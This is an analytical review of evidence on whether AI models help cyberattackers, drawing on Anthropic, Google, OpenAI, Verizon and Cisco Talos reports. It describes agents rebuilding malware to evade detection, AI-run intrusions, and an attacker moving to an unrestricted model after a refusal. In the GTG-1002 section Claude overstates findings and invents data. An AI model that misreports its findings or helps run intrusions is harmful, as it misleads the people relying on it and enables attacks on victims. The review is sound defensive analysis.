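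The hedges are appropriate because Anthropic doesn't report how many times the agents rebuilt a tool, how many hours each rebuild took or how long the new version went undetected. It also doesn't give a detection rate on victims' machines, which may run different security products from those the group could check against, or the same products with stricter settings. Microsoft published a report on one of the group's methods of delivering malware in July 2026, so rebuilding the tools did not keep the group's activity secret.

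Anthropic compares GTG-20006 with the older pattern of retooling, in which people presumably did most of the work. This baseline is also a problem, because attackers can automate conventional obfuscation with a script that applies a new disguise whenever a scanner flags the old one. The agents would have an advantage over such a script when the standard disguises stopped working and somebody had to work out why. This probably happens often to a group that attacks well-defended governments, and much less often to a criminal whose victims have poor security. Anthropic says that its published cases are its most notable ones and not typical misuse, so GTG-20006 does not show how many attackers get this benefit.

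### How both findings can hold

Unit 42 wrote that malware authors had not yet managed to use AI to get malware past an environment's defenses. Anthropic described a group that seems to have done at least part of this. The two sources cover different periods, as Unit 42's records end in June 2025 and Anthropic's cases begin in December. Both could be right even if the periods matched, because "AI helps malware evade detection" can mean two different things.

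The claim that AI helps malware avoid detection can mean that a model varies the code inside a running program. PROMPTFLUX's author intended this, and the commands that PROMPTSTEAL requested also varied, whether or not its author wanted them to. PROMPTSTEAL's fixed requests don't include whether a security product flagged the last version, so the next one may be no better at avoiding detection.

It can also mean that a model helps people redevelop a tool between deployments. GTG-20006's agents could detect when a security product had flagged the malware and try again before the new version was used on a victim. Each finished tool may be ordinary malware that never contacts a model. If Unit 42 had found such a tool on a customer's computer, the researchers might have had no reason to include it in a study of AI.

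Redeveloping a tool can help an attacker even if no single version is harder to detect. Suppose each version lasts D days before defenders detect it, and the attacker then stops using it and needs R days to replace it. The attacker has an undetected tool for D ÷ (D + R) of the time. The table uses invented numbers to compare a replacement time of ten days with one of a single day.

| Days before defenders detect a version | Share of time with an undetected tool, if replacement takes 10 days | The same, if replacement takes 1 day |
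|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 97% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 17% | 67% |

Within each row, every version is just as easy to detect as it was before, so a study that tests files one at a time would correctly find no evasion gain. But the attacker works faster, and this speed gain would still help with evasion because victims would face an undetected tool for more of the time.

The columns also quantify Anthropic's argument about costs. If defenders detect each version after two days instead of 30, the share of time that the slow attacker has an undetected tool falls from 75% to 17%. For the fast attacker, it falls only from 97% to 67%.

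All this assumes that defenders don't recognize a new version at first, which is plausible if they rely on signatures. If they instead detect something every version has to do, such as sending stolen documents out of the victim's network, they may catch a new version almost as soon as it runs. D is then close to zero, and so is the share of time the attacker goes undetected, however quickly the agents work. It would help a great deal to know what kind of detection flagged GTG-20006's tools and whether the rebuilt tools still did the same things to their victims, but Anthropic reports neither.

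### Noisy attacks

Defenders can also detect an intruder's activity on a network, even when there is no malware to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in March 2026 that attacks by the AI models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A noisy attack produces a lot of activity that defenders can notice, such as many failed attempts to log in.

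If that is right, handing an intrusion to a model could make it easier to detect. A patient expert might enter the same network and take the same data while setting off fewer alarms. An attacker might accept the extra alarms in return for speed, particularly if the victim has nobody watching them.

It is hard to tell how strong this evidence is, because the remark includes no figure or stated comparison, and ordinary scanning software is noisy too. Most tests of models on simulated networks also have no active defenders, so being quiet would do little to improve a model's results.

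The remark is also becoming outdated. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC described the latest test results as "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A more capable model might make fewer failed attempts, leaving less activity for defenders to detect. But it might also get further into a network and set off alarms that earlier models never reached.

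In a forecast published in May 2025, the NCSC had already predicted something closer to GTG-20006. The agency judged it highly likely that skilled attackers would be using AI-enabled automation for evasion and scale by 2027, and almost certain that they would keep experimenting with rapid changes to malware. It expected people to remain involved. The forecast is compatible with the remark about noise, since a model that is noisy when it carries out an intrusion may still be very good at rebuilding the tools used in one.

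### A comparison that would measure the gain

To measure an evasion gain, researchers need files they already know are malicious, so they can count the ones that security products miss. They would take a varied set of existing malware and compare three versions of each program: the original, one with conventional obfuscation and one altered with AI. Before testing, they would confirm on isolated machines that all three versions do the same things. Otherwise, they might mistake a version that no longer works for one that successfully evades detection.

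The researchers would then test every version against the same security products, with the same settings and on the same day, because vendors update their products often. They should report the evasion gain separately for signature and behavioural detection, since an average could hide a large effect on one and none on the other. Comparing the conventionally obfuscated versions with the originals would show whether that obfuscation was effective.

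Such a test needs far more than 12 files. Researchers would need nearly 400 independent files in each group to distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 50%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Testing each program in every version could reduce that number somewhat. Hundreds of versions of one program would not be enough because they are not independent, just as eight FunkSec files are not eight separate tests.

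A single-day test would still miss the benefit that GTG-20006 seems to have had. To measure it, researchers would have to follow equally skilled teams over several rounds, some using AI and some using the best conventional automation. They would record how long each team took to replace a detected tool, to measure the speed gain, and how long the replacement went undetected, to see whether the new versions were also harder to detect. They could publish both results without revealing what any team had changed.

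Security companies could get a rougher answer from records they already have. For files that their products at first allowed and later classed as malicious, they could compare the delay for AI-written malware with the delay for other malware of the same type and period. It is hard to know, however, which files a model helped to write. CANFAIL's comments revealed a model's involvement, but an attacker can delete comments. AI-written malware from more careful attackers would then be counted in the comparison group, making any difference due to AI look smaller than it was.

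## What AI developers' misuse records show

A company that runs a model can see what attackers ask it for, whereas malware analysts often have to guess whether a model helped write a file. When staff or automatic checks detect misuse, the company can close the account and study the requests. These misuse records cover hundreds of attackers, including some whose finished malware shows no sign of AI. But they rarely show what happened to victims, and they can't show what the same attackers would have managed without the model.

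### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study summarised each account's activity, picked out the attack methods and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which groups techniques under 14 broad aims, called tactics. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

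| What the attacker used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or weakening defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Interfering with security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers wanted help with preparation. Malware samples suggest that attackers often turn to AI for help evading detection, and the 84.4% figure supports this. But the figure counts people who sought help, whether or not their malware went undetected.

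Only 54 accounts used Claude to move through a network, which security researchers call lateral movement. Operational flexibility should be especially useful at that stage, because the best next step depends on what the attacker finds in the network. For most of the other accounts, any gain probably came from faster preparation or from tools that the attacker could not have written alone. But the records may miss some later activity, because an attacker could ask Claude for a program and then use it by hand on a network that Anthropic never sees.

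The percentages also can't be applied to everyone who misuses Claude. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, so they were unlikely to include somebody who asked two vague questions. The median account used 16 techniques, which is probably more than the median for all misuse. Attackers whom Anthropic never noticed are missing too, and some of them may have been more skilled or more careful. Even so, 832 accounts give a better picture of ordinary misuse than the few notable cases described at length in Anthropic's threat reports.

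### A score for concern

Anthropic rates each account with its AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers how clearly the user means harm, how skilled they seem, what other intelligence links them to attacks and how they try to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how far the model could enable the harm and how the user reaches it. Tools that let the model carry out actions score higher than a chat window.
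- **Impact (up to 30 points)** covers the actual or potential consequences of the AI's part in the operation.

Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient will fail. Anthropic adds them instead because it wants to know which accounts deserve attention. Suppose an attacker has built working malware with Claude but investigators have found no victim. The account might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Adding the scores gives 60, but multiplying them gives zero, and a company that multiplied would ignore the account until someone was harmed.

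Guru and colleagues also give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that could spread by itself. The user means no harm, but Anthropic would still want to know about it.

The paper acknowledges that its additive score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The score doesn't estimate uplift either, because it has no baseline for the attacker's results without AI. The paper sometimes treats it as if it did, for instance when it calls technical skill a weak predictor of how much uplift a model might provide. Skill adds points to the score, even though a skilled attacker needs the model less. An expert who asks Claude for a tool they have written ten times before could score highly for intent, skill and likely damage, yet save only an afternoon's work.

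### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. With this many accounts, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers carry out increasingly sophisticated operations more easily.

Most of the change seems to be from low risk to medium. The telecommunications company Verizon used 11 months of the same records in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which found that fewer than 1% of the 793 attackers, or at most seven people or groups, were in the high or critical categories. The growth in dangerous attackers is therefore smaller than the phrase "medium risk or higher" might suggest.

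Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise in the share of accounts at medium risk or higher. There were about 0.50 such accounts for every low-risk account in the first half and about 1.28 in the second. By a rough calculation, detection could explain the whole rise if Anthropic became two and a half times better at finding and documenting the riskier accounts, compared with the low-risk ones. That would be a big improvement in six months, so detection probably isn't the whole explanation. A more capable model could also raise the scores, because part of ARiES measures what the model can contribute.

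The requests themselves changed modestly. Between the two halves, observations of attackers looking for user accounts on a system rose by 8.9%, and observations of automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Observations of attackers developing capabilities fell by 12%, and those of phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) fell by 8.6%. This is some evidence of a real shift from preparation towards live operations, since both growing activities normally happen after a break-in. But the median number of techniques stayed at 16, and attackers still used Claude mainly for the early stages.

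### What a count of techniques misses

How worrying an account was, as measured by its ARiES score, was only weakly related to the attacker's technical skill or the number of techniques used. The correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28 for technical skill and 0.27 for the number of techniques, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that technical skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores and the number of techniques for about 7%.

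The reported correlation with skill may be too low. Claude graded each user's skill from their requests and tool use, and errors in those grades would tend to weaken the correlation. For example, a person who pastes in expert code may look like an expert.

Hands-on use inside a network was a better guide. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, because Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of their most heavily weighted activities.

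They argue that a count of techniques misses orchestration, meaning how an attacker connects the steps of an attack. For example, two attackers might each use the same five techniques. The first asks a model for five programs, runs each one, reads the result and decides what to do next. The second builds a scaffold in which the model does all of this itself. The first may spend a week on one victim, while the second can start on another within minutes. The second has gained scale, and perhaps flexibility if the model copes well with surprises.

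GTG-1002, an espionage group in the records, received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, although several low-risk accounts used more. The catalogue of techniques had no entry for a model that chooses its own next step or runs several stages without a person. All 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue, but the study could record only what the catalogue already listed, so this is weak evidence that the attackers did nothing new. Anthropic is now discussing additions to the catalogue with MITRE.

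### How familiar the techniques were

The Verizon report also tested whether attackers used AI for unusual techniques. MITRE lists known malware and hacking tools and the techniques each one uses. For every AI-assisted technique in Anthropic's records, the researchers counted how many of these programs already used it. Across 9,897 observations, the median was 55 programs, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique that at most one of the programs used.

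In most cases, attackers wanted help with something that dozens of programs could already do. Verizon concludes that AI's main effect so far is "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". The researchers warn that this conclusion could soon be out of date, and the records they used end in February 2026.

The finding is good evidence that AI was not mainly giving these attackers methods that were new to everyone, but it is much weaker evidence about capabilities that were new to the individual attacker. Someone who can't program benefits from the 55 similar programs only if they can get one and make it work. Some of the 55 may be free to download, and so belong in the baseline of what attackers could do without AI, but others may be the private tools of espionage groups. Verizon also cautions that "rare" in its analysis does not mean novel, since even the rarest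 technique was already in the catalogue.

Unusually, the report then compares the requests with actual breaches. Of 837 observations of attackers seeking help to get into a system, 44% involved phishing. Phishing was the starting point for 16% of breaches in a separate collection from November 2024 to October 2025, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may be improving the language of phishing messages without making them more successful against organisations. Fraud against individuals may have become more successful, but the report doesn't cover it.

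A steady share is hard to interpret, though. If AI helped attackers carry out more breaches of every kind, phishing could remain at 16% of a much larger total. The share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%, and attackers often asked Claude for help with such flaws. But that rise might have happened without AI, because defenders also had more flaws to fix. The median organisation had 16 flaws from a US government list of those known to be under attack, up from 11, and organisations fully repaired 26% of them, down from 38%.

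### Google and OpenAI on productivity and novelty

In January 2025 Google published its first detailed assessment of how attackers were using its Gemini models. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a review by Google's security consulting business, Mandiant, recounts that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea used models to fix code, research software flaws and translate text. The groups largely failed to get around safety rules or gain novel offensive capabilities, and Google saw AI mainly as a way for attackers to be more productive. The review also describes how that view changed as attackers began to put models inside malware.

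Some of the review's claims go further than the evidence. For example, it says that malware such as PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL receives guidance based on its environment, but Google's analyses of the two families don't show this.

By February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group still saw productivity gains and no breakthroughs, but it had begun to connect requests with real operations. One attacker used Gemini to look for specific email addresses and account details, and soon afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign against Ukraine and the defence sector. This is better evidence than the requests alone, because it suggests that the attacker used the answers. It doesn't show whether anyone fell for the messages, or whether the attacker could have compiled the same list in an hour with a search engine.

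By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a move towards "industrial-scale application" of AI. It also reported that criminals had used AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, which SiliconANGLE (2026) called the first confirmed case of its kind. Google had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code included a made-up severity score.

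This is the closest case to new capability in Google's reports, but human experts also find zero-days, so the capability was probably not new to everyone. It may have been new to these criminals, if they could not have found the flaw with ordinary tools and enough time. They planned to use the exploit against many victims, but their own mistakes probably interfered.

Google's language became stronger in the autumn. Its September report, covered in Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), found that criminals and governments were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its next report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, where "agentic" describes AI that carries out a series of actions by itself. Google's shorter announcement, *Outpace automated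 cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" while promoting a Google product that defends against them.

Google's view has clearly changed since January 2025, but a larger role for AI does not by itself mean that attackers can do things nobody could do before. A model can autonomously run an attack from beginning to end with techniques that defenders have known for years, which would let the attacker operate at a much larger scale without any new capability.

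OpenAI's last clear judgement on whether its models give attackers new capabilities is more than a year old. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new tactics or novel offensive capabilities. OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". The company has an obvious interest in saying that its product gave criminals nothing new, but Google's and Anthropic's records pointed to the same conclusion at the time.

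OpenAI's later reports do little to update that judgement. The cases in its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), are scams, the targeting of individuals and covert propaganda. The October report was also about propaganda, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI says that attackers are using AI to develop malware faster and expand their operations, and that they do not need the most advanced models to cause real harm.

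Anthropic says that only one case in its September 2026 report involved its stronger Fable or Mythos-class models, and that case was illicit copying of a model's abilities. We can therefore learn little from the published misuse cases about what attackers could do with the best models available.

Each company also sees only what its own customers do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an attack. Someone might research a victim with one company's model, write malware with another's and fix it with an open model on their own computer. Each company would see a fairly minor request, and nobody would see how the attacker combined the models. OpenAI's finding was about its own models, so it could be correct even if attackers had gained new capabilities by combining them with others.

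### Logs from the attackers' own computers

Prompt logs avoid part of this problem. AI coding tools often store the user's requests on the user's own computer. Cisco Talos, the security team that analysed CLOSEDQUORUM, collected such logs from attackers who used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed the files online (Axios, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what the logs contained.

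The sample therefore over-represents careless people. Talos also chose its examples to illustrate a range of behaviour, so we can't infer from them how common each kind is. But the logs could include attackers whom no developer had noticed, and some of the files include results as well as requests.

One developer's misuse records can miss what an attacker does with another developer's model. A Spanish-speaking attacker asked a model to look for weaknesses in a messaging platform's apps. The model refused, and the attacker switched to one without such safety rules. The attacker's AI agent later copied a database with more than 1,300 users. The first model's developer might have recorded only a successful refusal.

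The logs also record many failures. One person who knew bulk email well but had weak programming skills used AI to build a large mailing system. Biasini judges that AI significantly expanded this person's practical reach, which suggests a capability new to that attacker. Yet the system's email authentication was broken throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit its messages. The AI spent a substantial share of the sessions repairing problems that its own earlier changes had caused, and a developer who only counted requests would count each of those repairs as further help.

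Another user, who may have been doing some legitimate security testing, had AI run a password-guessing program that tried about 1.9 million passwords, presumably at a very high hourly rate, but none worked. Ordinary software has long been able to guess passwords.

Other attackers got results. One turned public research into a system for stealing passwords and access keys on a large scale, and the recovered files contained data from 54 targets. In another case, an AI assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two sessions for an operator who mostly supplied goals and occasional hints. It found recordings from live camera services that the operator had no right to view, but failed to take over a server. Biasini also describes a toolkit that ran intrusions unattended, from finding a victim to securing lasting access. A count of techniques would miss the kind of orchestration involved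 in the last two cases.

An attacker who uses AI heavily may succeed for other reasons. One attacker hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with 582 connected at one point, and used AI heavily to manage servers. But the recovered conversations don't link the AI to the creation or deployment of the mining tools, so Talos could not attribute the operation's success to AI.

Biasini concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices produced malicious tools that worked only in a limited way and struggled to improve them, while experts built far more sophisticated ones. The apparent conflict with Anthropic's weak correlation of 0.28 arises because Talos looked at what attackers achieved, whereas ARiES rates how concerning an account is.

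Neither finding shows who gains the most from AI. If AI raised a novice's success rate from 5% to 30% and an expert's from 70% to 85%, the expert would still do far better with AI than the novice, as Talos found, but the novice would have gained 25 percentage points to the expert's 15. The logs and the banned accounts offer some evidence of how often attackers succeed with AI, but almost none of how often they would succeed without it.

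## Case reports of intrusions carried out with AI

A case report follows one group of attackers through an operation, and often includes the victims and results that are missing from a count of banned accounts. But it describes only what happened with AI. To judge what the same attackers could have done without AI, we have to rely on what investigators learned about their skills, numbers and methods.

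### GTG-1002 and the 80–90% figure

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

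Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, which included looking for weaknesses, exploiting them and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved each move to a more serious stage. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. If each job takes four hours of Claude's time and ten minutes of a person's, one person could in principle supervise about two dozen jobs at once.

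That would be a large gain in scale, but we can't calculate it from the 80–90% figure. Automating that share of the work would let the same staff do five to ten times as much if they would otherwise have done it all by hand, but hackers without AI also automate some of their work. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and its own software mostly connected these tools to Claude. The tools already automate a lot of work, and anyone can run them without a model. Claude took over choosing a tool, reading its output and deciding what to try next. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many hours the group would have spent on those tasks.

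Anthropic also points out that Claude made several requests per second at its busiest, which no person could do. That speed is good evidence that nobody was directing each step, but weaker evidence of uplift, because an ordinary scanner also works much faster than a person.

Claude's mistakes reduced the time the group saved by using it. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The time needed for checking depends on how many findings are false. If a model reports 50 findings, only 10 are real, and each takes ten minutes to check, the operator spends more than eight hours checking, or 50 minutes for each real finding.

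Anthropic says that GTG-1002 reached a scale typically associated with nation-state campaigns. But the group was itself state-sponsored and well resourced, so it could probably have carried out similar intrusions by assigning more people. The case is therefore much better evidence of a gain in scale than of new capability. Anthropic adds that less experienced groups can now "potentially" mount attacks like this. That would be a new capability for those groups, but an operation run by professionals is poor evidence that they have it.

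Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's report. The company didn't name the victims or publish technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own records, though it later published such traces for several of its 2026 cases. It also didn't explain how it weighted different kinds of work to arrive at its figure of 80–90%, and a thousand automated scans may matter less than one decision about which network to enter.

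Five months later, Sandra Joyce, who heads Google Threat Intelligence, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely seen outside laboratories (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). Both companies' accounts could be true, since Anthropic was describing one campaign against about 30 targets. By September 2026, however, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

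### Familiar attacks at greater speed

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several clusters of criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One operator searched 1.8 million Android apps for access keys that developers had left inside. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a different intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen key to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

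ShinyHunters had already carried out several large thefts, so stealing data on this scale was not new to the collective. A conventional program can also search any number of apps for keys. The three-hour intrusion might be better evidence of a speed gain, but Anthropic doesn't report how long the same affiliates used to take. An experienced intruder with a powerful stolen key can also move quickly without AI.

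AI may have given these criminals more flexibility too. They often gave the model a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of victims, and let it work out how each victim's systems were organised. Anthropic says the operators frequently did not understand those systems themselves. If an affiliate could not have learned to understand them in a reasonable time, the model's help might even amount to new capability.

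Another criminal in the same report, GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, slightly changing one method for each. The changes followed differences between the targets, so they look more like adaptation than random variation. The clearest gain is again in speed, since a person could also make slight changes to a script, and Anthropic does not say how many of the 30 attacks worked.

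Google's best-known example of speed comes from the second quarter of 2026, when a criminal, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot to set up a group of agents there. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses and collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). They also fixed problems along the way without an operator. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers considered the operation's speed and independence important, and did not think it involved a new hacking technique.

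The accounts differ slightly on what the six hours include. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* seems to count the first break-in at one point, but later counts only planning, building and running the campaign. The attacker had prepared written instructions for the agents. If these took a week to write and test, the six-hour figure leaves out much of the work.

How much time AI saved also depends on what the attacker would otherwise have had to build. Suppose a programmer needs 16 hours to write the software for such a campaign, AI cuts this to 2 hours, and the scanning takes 4 hours either way. AI then saves 14 hours.

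| | Without AI | With AI | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the software | 16 hours | 2 hours | 8 |
| First campaign, including building | 20 hours | 6 hours | 3.3 |
| Second campaign with the same software | 4 hours | 4 hours | 1 |

In this invented example, AI makes building the software eight times faster but gives no advantage in a second campaign against similar targets. The advantage would last longer if the targets kept changing or the software kept breaking, since the agents could then make repairs that would otherwise require a programmer. Google says the agents used by the attacker it described fixed problems in real time, but the published accounts don't include how often this happened or how difficult the problems were.

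ITPro compares the operation's speed and scale to those of larger groups with more resources. The comparison is useful if the attacker worked alone, but Google has not said how many people were involved or how skilled they were.

### Attacks built from patches

Studying a published software patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Attackers can then target people who haven't installed the patch yet. They did this long before language models existed, but it took time and expertise.

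In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an AI system had studied patches for popular web applications, written exploits for the flaws and launched them, all without a person. Google's researchers found the system on an exposed server. Google had not seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws in this way before. Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that only two months earlier the company had reported no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets.

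Google's description supports a gain in speed and scale. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (Markovic, 2026), Google wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that the new challenge was how fast and how widely attackers could exploit known weaknesses. Google also thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use models on patched flaws than to look for zero-days, because a patch gives the model limited material to study.

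A faster attacker can reach more victims with the same exploit. If 10% of the remaining vulnerable websites install the patch each day, an attacker who is ready after one day can reach 90% of the original sites, while one who needs a week can reach only 48% (0.9⁷). The faster attacker has nearly twice as many possible victims.

It is less clear how much the AI system achieved. The server held data stolen from victims, which suggests that at least one of the operator's intrusions had succeeded. But Markovic reports that the server also held conventional attack scripts, including some for guessing passwords. A note in the configuration described the AI system as a "pilot". The published accounts don't specify which thefts, if any, the AI system carried out. To attribute a theft to the AI system, Google would need logs connecting an exploit the system wrote to a particular victim.

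In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print management software before the flaws were public. After disclosure, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day, according to Riley. Four days after disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations with exploits that the security company GreyNoise believes a model helped to write. Neither figure comes with a comparison time for equally skilled people working on the same flaws without AI.

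An exploit that a model produces quickly may not work. Markovic describes defenders having to deal with many AI-written exploits that supposedly work but don't. A researcher who counted every published exploit as a success would overestimate the gain from AI.

### Previously unknown flaws

Finding a zero-day is the strongest candidate for new capability in these cases. But some people can do it without AI, so whether AI gave the attackers a new capability depends largely on how skilled they already were.

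GTG-10007 was a Chinese-speaking espionage operation that targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its operators were undergraduates studying computing. The operation set up AI agents to look for flaws around the clock. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the operators confirmed them in their own laboratory. A continuous search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

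The two students were part of a talented team that might have found some of the flaws without AI, so the case does not establish that AI turned them into expert hackers. One of them had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was being interviewed for an offensive hacking job at another. The students also worked with other people, who shared tools and infrastructure.

The group's earlier record would help distinguish new capability from speed. If its members used to find one flaw a month, a dozen confirmed flaws would mean they had become 12 times faster. If they had tried for a year and found nothing, the same dozen would be strong evidence of new capability. Anthropic doesn't report that record. It says the attackers it found doing this kind of research used Claude to "meaningfully accelerate the pace", which is a claim about speed.

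Some of the dozen "possible" zero-days may also have been false alarms. Anthropic reports that the group tried to exploit the same kinds of equipment at several government organisations, but doesn't say whether it used any of the newly found flaws to get into a victim's network. The group could therefore have gained much more in research than in successful attacks.

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software providers in spring 2026. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. So the exploit probably doesn't account for most of the break-ins, although Anthropic calls it the campaign's signature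 technique.

The activist also built a search engine for people connected to the targeted political movement and filled it with tens of millions of rows of stolen and leaked data. Skilled programmers could do each part of this without AI, but the whole would be a lot of work for one person in a few months. The case is therefore good evidence that AI increases how much one person can do.

Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into advanced attackers. That would be new capability only if the activist was low-level to begin with, and Anthropic doesn't describe what this person had done before or how well they could program. Working alone doesn't show that the attacker was a beginner, since an expert may also prefer to work alone.

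The zero-day case from Google in May 2026 raises a different problem, because it is uncertain what the model did. Criminals had a script that could bypass a popular system management tool's two-factor authentication, the extra check many websites require after a password. They still needed a valid username and password. Google Threat Intelligence Group found the script before the criminals could carry out their planned mass attack, and worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan.

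Google bases its confidence that a model was involved on the invented severity score mentioned earlier, the script's many explanatory notes, and its tidy layout, which resembled a programming textbook. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence about who found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

Google's argument about how the flaw was discovered rests partly on the kind of flaw. The programmer had built a mistaken assumption about trust into the login process, and the program ran as written. Conventional tools for finding flaws mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss errors like this. Google says the best language models are good at finding them because they can compare what the code does with what the programmer seems to have intended.

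That makes a model's involvement more plausible and suggests why AI might do better than conventional tools. But experienced people also find errors of this kind by reading code, and "the best tools available" without AI include code review by experts. Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini, so it presumably has no record of any conversation in which a model found the flaw. Such a record could show whether the criminals pointed the model to the faulty code or simply asked it to look for problems.

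### The gains each case supports

| Operation | Best-supported gain | Likely result without AI | Evidence that would test this |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Scale | Similar intrusions with more staff | Staff hours on the group's earlier campaigns |
| GTG-50014 | Speed and scale, with some flexibility | Similar thefts from fewer victims | The affiliates' earlier times and victim counts |
| Six-hour credential theft | Speed | A similar campaign after longer preparation | Time an equally skilled programmer needs to build the same software |
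| Exploitation of patched flaws, November 2026 | Speed | Exploits ready later, with fewer sites still vulnerable | Logs linking the AI system to particular victims |
| GTG-10007 | Speed, possibly new capability | Fewer new flaws, or none | The team's discoveries before it used AI |
| GTG-50029 | Scale, possibly new capability | A smaller or slower campaign | The activist's earlier work |
| Zero-day of May 2026 | Possibly new capability | Unknown | The criminals' conversations with the model |

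The third column is a judgement, and someone who knew the attackers might disagree with it. It is most reliable for GTG-1002 and GTG-50014, because espionage services and ShinyHunters did this kind of work before they had AI agents. It is least reliable for the three zero-day cases, where a small difference in the attackers' prior skill would change the judgement.

None of the seven cases is good evidence that AI helps attackers evade detection. The best example of that is still GTG-20006's rebuilt malware. Google says the AI attack tools it has seen "trade stealth for velocity", as Markovic reports, and leave traces that make them easier to catch. The agents in the six-hour theft had some cover because their traffic came from a legitimate organisation's addresses. That cover came from breaking into the organisation's systems, and an ordinary script running there would have had it too.

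### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) calls it the biggest hack in crypto history and attributes it to North Koreans. Landymore (2026) reports in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* that Binance's investigation found the thieves had spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

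The AI tool used in the Binance hack was one of Binance's own, not the attacker's. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that this tool was the only new element and that the other steps did not need AI.

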